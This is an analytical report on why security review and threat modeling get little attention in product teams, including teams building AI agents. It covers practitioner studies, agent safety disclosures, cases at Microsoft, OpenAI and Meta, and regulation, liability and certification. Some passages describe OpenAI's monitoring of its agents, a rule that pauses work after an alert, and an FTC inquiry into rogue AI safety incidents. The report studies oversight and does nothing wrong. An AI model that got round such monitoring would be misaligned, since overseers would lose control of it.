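Suppose one specialist supports 75 developers in ten teams. If each team needs four reviews a year, and each review takes the specialist two days including preparation and the report, the reviews take 80 days, or more than a third of a working year. This is possible, but the specialist also has to help with training, code review, testing and incidents. A team that reopens its review whenever an agent gets a new tool or model could easily need more than four reviews a year. These firms all have a security programme and chose to have it assessed, so other companies probably have fewer specialists.

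What the firms do with their specialists is also informative. The scorecard in Black Duck's *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)* covers the 121 firms in the 2025 edition:

| Activity | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Hire outside penetration testers | 86% |
| Review security features, such as login | 82% |
| Review the design of high-risk applications | 46% |
| Analyze architecture using a defined process | 31% |

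In the scorecard, 46% of firms review the designs of their riskiest applications, while nearly twice as many pay outsiders to attack their software. The scorecard records only whether a firm does something, not how often or how well, so the 46% may include firms that review just a few designs.

### Whom the researchers interviewed

All 13 Dutch participants had dedicated security roles, and most of them actively promoted threat modeling. None of their organisations had tried it and given up. The researchers don't know whether the sponsor approached anyone who declined. The sample therefore probably makes threat modeling look more common and more popular than it is in large organisations generally.

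It also means that the product owners' own accounts are missing. An owner whom a security specialist describes as uninterested might say that the threats were vague, or that fixing them would have broken something customers needed. The practitioners who read automatically generated threat reports for the vaccination system also had trouble acting on them. Security staff may also overestimate how much developers like the sessions, since few developers will tell the facilitator that they were bored.

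For the Swedish study *Threat Modelling and Vulnerability Assessment for IoT Solutions*, Parvanov, Tsagkidis and de Oliveira Neto interviewed eight people connected with QRTECH, a consultancy that develops internet-connected devices. They were mainly developers, architects and project managers, plus one cybersecurity expert. The interviewees looked for threats throughout development but didn't consistently use any formal method. One developer said, "it's just common sense". In a survey, this company might or might not count as doing threat modeling, depending on how the question was worded.

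Parvanov and colleagues also examined the requirements, bug reports, code changes and diagrams from a finished project. These showed how the team had handled secure communication, device protection and login, which also came up often in the interviews. Such records are a good way to check whether people do what they say, but they can't show a threat that nobody considered. The study covers only one company, and the researchers chose interviewees partly for convenience.

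Practice also differs between industries. Verreydt and colleagues cite interviews by Jamil and others with security experts who work on cyber-physical systems, such as computer-controlled machinery. Their security teams did the threat modeling themselves and only asked developers and architects for information. This may save developers time, but they miss the training that the Dutch participants valued.

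Practitioners are a good source on what they do, what gets in their way and what they believe, but a much less reliable one on how many incidents they prevented, because they can't see what would have happened otherwise. Dutch participants said that threat modeling during a purchase later prevented a ransomware attack. They may be right, and a specific case is better evidence than a general impression. But an ordinary procurement checklist might have produced the same security requirement, and one success doesn't show how many attacks the reviews failed to prevent. One participant called the value of threat modeling "an article of faith". In the New York study, researchers could compare some of the participants' claims with 120 days of security records.

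### Security Compass's survey

Larger surveys cover more companies, but they don't solve this problem. Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025) reports answers from 130 people, mostly in the United States, at companies with at least 500 developers. Security Compass sells threat-modeling products, so it has an interest in the results.

Fewer than half of the respondents' companies do threat modeling for every release, and a third do it for more than three-quarters of their applications. This is still much more than the Dutch participants described. The companies may be more diligent, but the survey recruited people who said they were competent in secure coding, and some may have overstated what their employers do.

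The company also calculates that threat modeling takes more than 12 days in total. It asked how long each of five tasks takes, such as drawing diagrams and holding meetings, and counted "hours" as 0.3 days, "days" as three and "weeks" as 15. For every task, most respondents chose less than a day. Only 8% to 11% chose "weeks", but those answers contribute about seven of the 12 days. By the same method, a team that took "hours" for all five tasks would have a total of 1.5 days. A manager who reads the 12-day total might decide against threat modeling, or buy software to speed it up, because of a few unusually slow companies.

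Security Compass reports that threat modeling and security requirements offset almost two-thirds of serious vulnerabilities. This figure comes from respondents' own estimates, with no comparison group of similar applications that had no threat model. The company also concludes that automation "works", partly because 70% of people who manage security requirements with automated software also update them automatically. That shows people use the software, but not that their products are safer.

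Half of the respondents judge threat modeling by whether it makes the security team more efficient, while 31% look for a fall in incidents or breaches. None said their company doesn't formally measure the effectiveness of threat modeling, although the Dutch practitioners found it very hard to measure.

### What is known about agentic products

For agentic products, the best data cover what developers publish. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, eight of them about safety, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries.

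| What the developer had made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A safety report (system card) for the agent itself | 4 |
| Evidence of testing by a third party | 3 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Some other developers had published evaluations of the underlying model, but these can't show how the model behaves once it has tools and memory. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no internal safety results. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* says that only four of the 13 agents with "frontier levels" of autonomy disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

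At least four agents had a safety evaluation, but there may be more because a company can test its agent and keep the results private. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm run penetration tests but didn't publish the methods or results. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. Some developers may not have bothered to reply. Still, several developers published capability results without comparable safety results, so a general reluctance to publish tests can't be the only reason safety results are missing.

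A system card also isn't a threat model. A developer could test an agent's behaviour thoroughly without asking where its data goes, or review its design carefully without publishing a system card. The Index also leaves out agents built for one narrow purpose, so it wouldn't cover a support agent like the shop's.

Many companies that adopt agents will need to do their own review. Of the 13 enterprise products in the Index, seven let customers set up guardrails but document no sandboxing or other containment. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform can't anticipate every use and that customers can't inspect the model. They also cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

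The Index doesn't cover how many of those organisations review an agent before deploying it. Black Duck says leading organisations in its latest BSIMM study are applying design review and risk assessment to "AI-enabled development", but it gives no percentage. That phrase also covers ordinary software that developers write with AI, and the risks of such software differ from those of an agent that can issue refunds.

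Researchers surveying companies that have adopted threat modeling could ask for the dates of the first review and the launch, and for one change that the review led to. They should ask the product owner and the security team the same questions separately, because a review that only the security team remembers probably didn't change much.

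## Why security review stays marginal in product teams, and what has changed that

When teams ignored the threats they had found, the Dutch practitioners mostly blamed a lack of time. But a company decides how its staff spend their time, and that decision depends on what it gains from a review and loses by skipping one.

### Who pays when security fails

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One example was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on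 security.

This comparison covers only four countries, whose banks probably differed in other ways too. But if spending mattered most, the European banks should have done better.

Anderson concluded that we should expect problems whenever the party who could protect a system isn't the one who suffers when it fails. For instance, computer owners might pay $100 to protect their own machines but wouldn't pay even $1 to stop criminals from using those machines to attack Amazon.

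For example, suppose a software company is about to sell a support agent to online shops. The agent has a 5% chance of leaking customers' data in its first year, which would cost $4 million in total. The company would bear a fifth of that cost, through lost contracts and legal fees, and the shops and their customers would bear the rest. A four-week security review would halve the chance of a leak, but the delay would cost the company $50,000 in profit.

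| | For the company | For everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the review | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss that the review prevents | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit lost to the delay | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Net effect of the review | −$30,000 | +$50,000 |

The review is worth doing when everyone's losses are counted, but the company is better off skipping it. Even a perfect review would save the company only its own $40,000 share of the expected loss, which is less than the review costs. The company would choose the review if it had to bear more than half of the total loss, or if the review delayed the launch by 11 days instead of 28.

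### Why customers don't punish insecure products

Customers could solve this problem by paying more for secure products, but they usually can't tell which products are secure. Anderson borrows the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000, but nobody will sell a good car for that, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a shop comparing two AI support agents can see which one answers faster, but not which one has narrower database credentials.

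Launching early can also win a market. Many technology products become more valuable as more people use them, and switching to a rival is expensive, so an early leader may keep its lead. Anderson considers it perfectly rational in such markets to say "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". His argument fits an agent platform that attracts outside developers well, but it fits a support agent less well, because one shop gains little when another installs the same agent.

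Fixing problems in version 3 also gives attackers a head start. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. Anderson gives a defender with 10 million hours a 10% chance of having found that bug, but his assumptions imply about 1%, which strengthens his point. Real bugs aren't all equally hard to find, so both sides would probably find the easy ones first. The example still shows why it is better to remove a whole class of bugs through one design change than to look for them individually, and such changes are easier before launch.

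### Incentives inside a company

A review that would benefit the company may not benefit the person who decides whether to hold it. Unlike a launch, a prevented leak has no date, no revenue and no team that gets the credit. In the example, about 95 of every 100 companies that skipped the review would have no leak in the first year, compared with 97 or 98 of those that held it. A manager who skips the review will therefore nearly always seem to have made the right decision.

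Late reviews make this worse. If reviewers first see the product two weeks before launch, any serious fix delays the launch, and the reviewers look like the cause. If they can only advise, the product manager has to weigh a definite delay against a possible loss. The same manager often also decides whether to accept the remaining risk, most of which may fall on customers.

Reviewers have biased incentives too. People will blame them for an incident but rarely for delaying a useful product by a month, so a reviewer with an unlimited veto might block too much.

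All of this is plausible, but it describes how people might behave. Three companies' records give a better idea of how they do.

### Microsoft after the 2023 intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers associated with the Chinese government broke into Microsoft-hosted mailboxes at 22 organisations. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of US officials and outside experts that investigated major incidents. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

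The hackers had a signing key that let them forge the digital passes Microsoft's systems accept as proof of identity. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it stopped replacing such keys manually after a large cloud outage that year and didn't prioritise building an automatic system. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it give access to business and government ones. Other large cloud providers had redesigned their identity systems after attacks in 2009.

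The State Department spotted the intrusion using a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. Anderson describes selling basic and premium versions as common in software, but in this case it left customers with cheaper licences without a record that could reveal a break-in. The Board said that restricting such logs to premium licences should stop.

These decisions are well documented, but the motives are less clear. The Board inferred from the decisions that Microsoft's culture "deprioritized" security investment and risk management. Cybersecurity Dive's account of the finding was that the culture put speed to market and product features first. That may be true, but Microsoft stopped replacing keys after an outage, so its immediate aim may have been to keep the service running. The case also isn't clear evidence of a skipped pre-launch review, since the key was seven years old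 when the hackers used it.

Microsoft accepted the criticism. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company was following the Board's recommendations, and HR Brew (2024) reported that Microsoft would factor security into executives' pay and employees' performance reviews. TechRadar's *Microsoft is tying executive pay to security performance* reported that a hack would mean no bonuses for anyone.

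Security determines only a small part of the target pay of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, which explains executive pay to shareholders, lists a target cash bonus of $7.5 million, of which 10%, or $750,000, depends on security. His $50 million target stock award depends on revenue growth and shareholder returns. Including his $2.5 million salary, security accounts for about 1.25% of his target pay.

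Microsoft's board rated Satya Nadella's security performance at 140% of target, which was worth $1.05 million. Its reasons were mostly activities, such as assigning the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to security work, and didn't include a count of incidents. The year before, Nadella had asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the company's security failures, as GeekWire reported, but his total pay still rose 63%, to $79 million.

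Nadella's stock award gives him some reason to care about security, because a bad enough breach could hurt Microsoft's revenue and share price. But a manager choosing between a feature and a security fix would conclude from his pay structure that growth matters far more.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities. GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that testing had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Sources also said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with rivals such as Meta and Google.

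OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test unfinished versions of models, but the company said the tested versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder.

The shorter timetable is fairly well supported, but a week of automated testing could cover more than a month of manual testing. Neither side published figures that would settle whether the tests found fewer problems. The claim about rivals fits Anderson's theory, but it came from unnamed people describing someone else's motive.

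Releases later became even faster. In 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one vice president, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint, quotes Chen's memo as saying that "release cycles have come down greatly". The newsletter also expresses concern about the reporting line. This structure could weaken the safety staff or involve them earlier in research decisions, and the organisation chart alone doesn't show which.

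The Hugging Face intrusion changed OpenAI's priorities, at least for a while. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors.

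Under one new rule, when monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June, responders reviewed an alert about the same agents and advised that the test could continue. The new rule shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to continue.

This is good evidence that a company will accept expensive delays for safety, though it comes from OpenAI's own account and followed a very public failure. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A company that fears losing ground by slowing down alone has an obvious reason to want rules that also bind its rivals. A market leader might also want rules that newcomers would struggle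 to meet, and we can't tell from the call which motive matters more.

### Automated risk review at Meta

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) drew on internal documents about how Meta checks new features for privacy risks and other harms. Previously, a feature couldn't reach billions of users until human risk assessors approved it. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" listing the risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements and launches. Human review is no longer the default, and product teams mostly decide whether to ask for it. According to the documents, Meta would automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

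Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. His is the clearest account of a company's internal incentives in the three cases, although he had left Meta about three years before he spoke to NPR.

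Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, which it audits, and that people would still handle novel and complex issues. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and a person handles any issue the rules don't cover. He confirmed that Meta uses the questionnaire and issues instant decisions.

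The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software that applies a written rule about deleting data may well be more reliable than a busy reviewer. If 90% of changes are routine, automating their review could give reviewers much more time for the other 10%, as long as Meta doesn't cut the number of reviewers. The risk is that a team will answer the questionnaire in a way that makes an unusual product look routine. NPR reported that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people, where such a mistake would matter most.

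The documents show that product teams gained power over launches, but not that more harmful features have reached users. Neither Meta nor its critics gave figures on that.

Newer agents are harder to judge because most developers in Staufer and colleagues' index published no internal safety results, and a developer may have reviewed its product carefully without publishing the results.

### Rules that require analysis before sale

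Some industries no longer leave the decision entirely to the seller. The main legal duties in three of these rules are roughly as follows:

| Rule | What the manufacturer must do | Who checks | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (medical devices) | Submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components, and have processes that reasonably assure security | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before sale | Applications since March 29, 2023 |
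| UN Regulation 155 (vehicles) | Run a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, treat them and test the result | A national approval authority, before sale | In the EU, new types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (most products with software) | Assess the product's security risks and use the results throughout design and development | Usually the manufacturer itself; authorities can act afterwards | Reporting duties from September 11, 2026; main duties from December 11, 2027 |

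In its guidance, the FDA asks device makers for a threat model. A reviewer at the FDA or a vehicle approval authority doesn't work for the company and can keep the product off the market, which removes two of the problems inside firms. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly relies on self-assessment, so it resembles Meta's questionnaire more than the FDA's review, but its penalties are heavier. Breaches of its main requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

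These rules clearly affect what companies sell. In 2024, Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU because updating the old design to meet the vehicle rules would have cost too much. Whether they reduce incidents is much less clear. No regulator seems to have published a before-and-after comparison, and one would be difficult to make because cars and medical devices have also become more connected.

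The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act should eventually provide better data. At first they will probably make the record look worse, because manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities they could previously have kept private.

The online shop's support agent would probably fall outside all three rules. It isn't a vehicle or a medical device, and the Cyber Resilience Act mainly covers products that companies place on the market, not a service a shop runs for its own customers.

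The EU's AI Act requires risk management for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed it to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. An ordinary support agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

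### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate whether a company treated consumers unfairly or misled them, but it doesn't approve AI products before launch. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) first reported that the agency sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026. According to Curi's unnamed source, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

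OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC's demand for documents isn't a finding that either company broke the law.

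The inquiry could make early review more attractive, because a company that identified a risk and dealt with it will have records to show. But a record of a risk it identified and ignored would be embarrassing, so some companies might write less down. One Dutch practitioner predicted the same reaction to compliance requirements. A regulator could discourage this by treating a missing threat model as worse than an imperfect one.

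The FTC can also have a lasting effect on how a company reviews its products. Current and former Meta employees told NPR that a 2012 agreement with the agency has required the company to hold privacy reviews. The agreement kept review in place for over a decade, but apparently left Meta considerable freedom over who or what does the reviewing.

### Making companies bear more of the loss

Liability has the best evidence of the remedies here, because the cash-machine comparison shows that banks behaved differently depending on who had to pay for disputed withdrawals. The evidence is old and comes from banking, where a disputed withdrawal has a definite value. It is much harder to prove which company's agent leaked someone's address, or how much the leak harmed them.

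EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not a leaked address by itself, so the directive would do little to change the company's decision in the worked example.

Insurance could turn an uncertain future loss into a bill that a manager sees every year. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells insurance for AI agents and wrote AIUC-1, the audit standard that Schneider compared with OWASP's list. Its cofounder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass the audit could get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags. But insurers don't have decades of claims data for agents, as they do for cars, and agents change with every new model.

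Without liability, insurance also gives companies little reason to hold a review. Insurers base premiums on the losses they expect to pay, so if the company in the example bears only a fifth of the damage from a leak, its premium will reflect an expected loss of $40,000, not $200,000. Even an accurate discount for holding the review would be worth only about $20,000, still less than the cost of the delay.

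### What a certificate is worth

Buyers can't easily tell which agents are safer, and a certificate is supposed to show them. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls and requires new technical tests every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get insurance based on it, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, but that number doesn't show how many succeeded.

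Anderson was sceptical of certificates that the seller pays for. Under the Orange Book, an older US scheme, the government evaluated the products it intended to rely on. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories, so they had a reason to look for the one that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson said the scheme hadn't worked satisfactorily in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had been involved in. Disputed cases are likely to be the worst ones, but the incentive he describes is real.

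AIUC-1 shares part of this problem. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent the audit covers. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated.

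AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused many claims. That risk is a better safeguard than the Common Criteria had, provided the insurance business is large enough compared with the income from certificates. It applies only to losses that the policies cover.

In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry. This makes the certificate more visible, but it isn't an independent endorsement, because Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says the Alliance helped develop the standard. Zeltser advises treating a certificate as useful evidence that someone tested the agent, then asking which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A public comparison of incident rates at certified and uncertified companies would be more informative, but AIUC-1 is probably too new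 for one.

Buyers can also make demands. Zeltser thinks customer requests are the clearest reason for a vendor to seek certification. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted the US government to use its position as a major customer, for example by checking cloud providers' security practices every year and naming those that refuse to answer. A small shop has no such leverage over a large AI company, but it can choose a different supplier or give the agent fewer permissions. The evidence that procurement helps is mostly anecdotal. For example, the Dutch participants believed that threat modeling during a purchase had prevented a ransomware attack.

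### Changing who decides

A company can also change its own process without waiting for a law or an insurer. The most direct way to address teams ignoring reviewers' advice is to let reviewers block a launch. The vehicle rules show that this power can keep a product off the market, and Meta's earlier process shows that a very large software company can operate with it. Neither case provides a measure of how many incidents it prevented.

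Giving someone the power to stop work isn't enough, because they may still make the wrong decision. The staff who saw OpenAI's June alert advised against stopping the test, though they could have recommended it. A default like OpenAI's new 30-minute rule may help more, because work stops unless someone can justify continuing. A product team could do the same by automatically blocking any release that lacks a threat model.

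Naming a person to accept each remaining risk takes little effort, and it prevents everyone from assuming that somebody else is responsible. But if that person is the product manager, the existing conflict of interest remains. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive to hold senior officers accountable for a public security plan with deadlines, which at least puts the decision above the level of a single launch. There is little direct evidence on whether naming owners reduces incidents.

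The evidence on pay has the same gap, and Microsoft's scheme suggests that companies will keep the portion tied to security small. A larger portion could also backfire, because executives who lose money whenever their company reports an incident have a reason to report fewer. It would be safer to reward things that are harder to hide, such as fixing serious threats by an agreed date or passing an attack test that outsiders run.

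### The cost of mandatory review

The worked example leaves out the benefit customers may get from an earlier launch. Suppose the support agent would save shops $60,000 during the four weeks of the review. The delay then costs $110,000 in total, more than the $100,000 of expected harm that the review prevents. A law requiring the review would make people worse off on average. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a medical device that could save lives during the months it waits for approval.

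Mandatory review can also favour large companies. A $50,000 review is 10% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500,000 a year, but 0.01% for one that makes $500 million. The large company can reuse its lawyers, templates and test systems for the next product. If small competitors give up, buyers have fewer alternatives, and the remaining companies have less reason to compete on security.

It makes more sense to base the requirement on what the agent can do than to exempt small companies. An exemption would solve this problem, but a small company's agent can leak a mailbox as easily as a large company's. An agent that only searches public help pages could launch after a short questionnaire, while one that can issue refunds or read private email would need a human reviewer from outside the product team. Meta's two-track process could work this way if product teams didn't choose the track.
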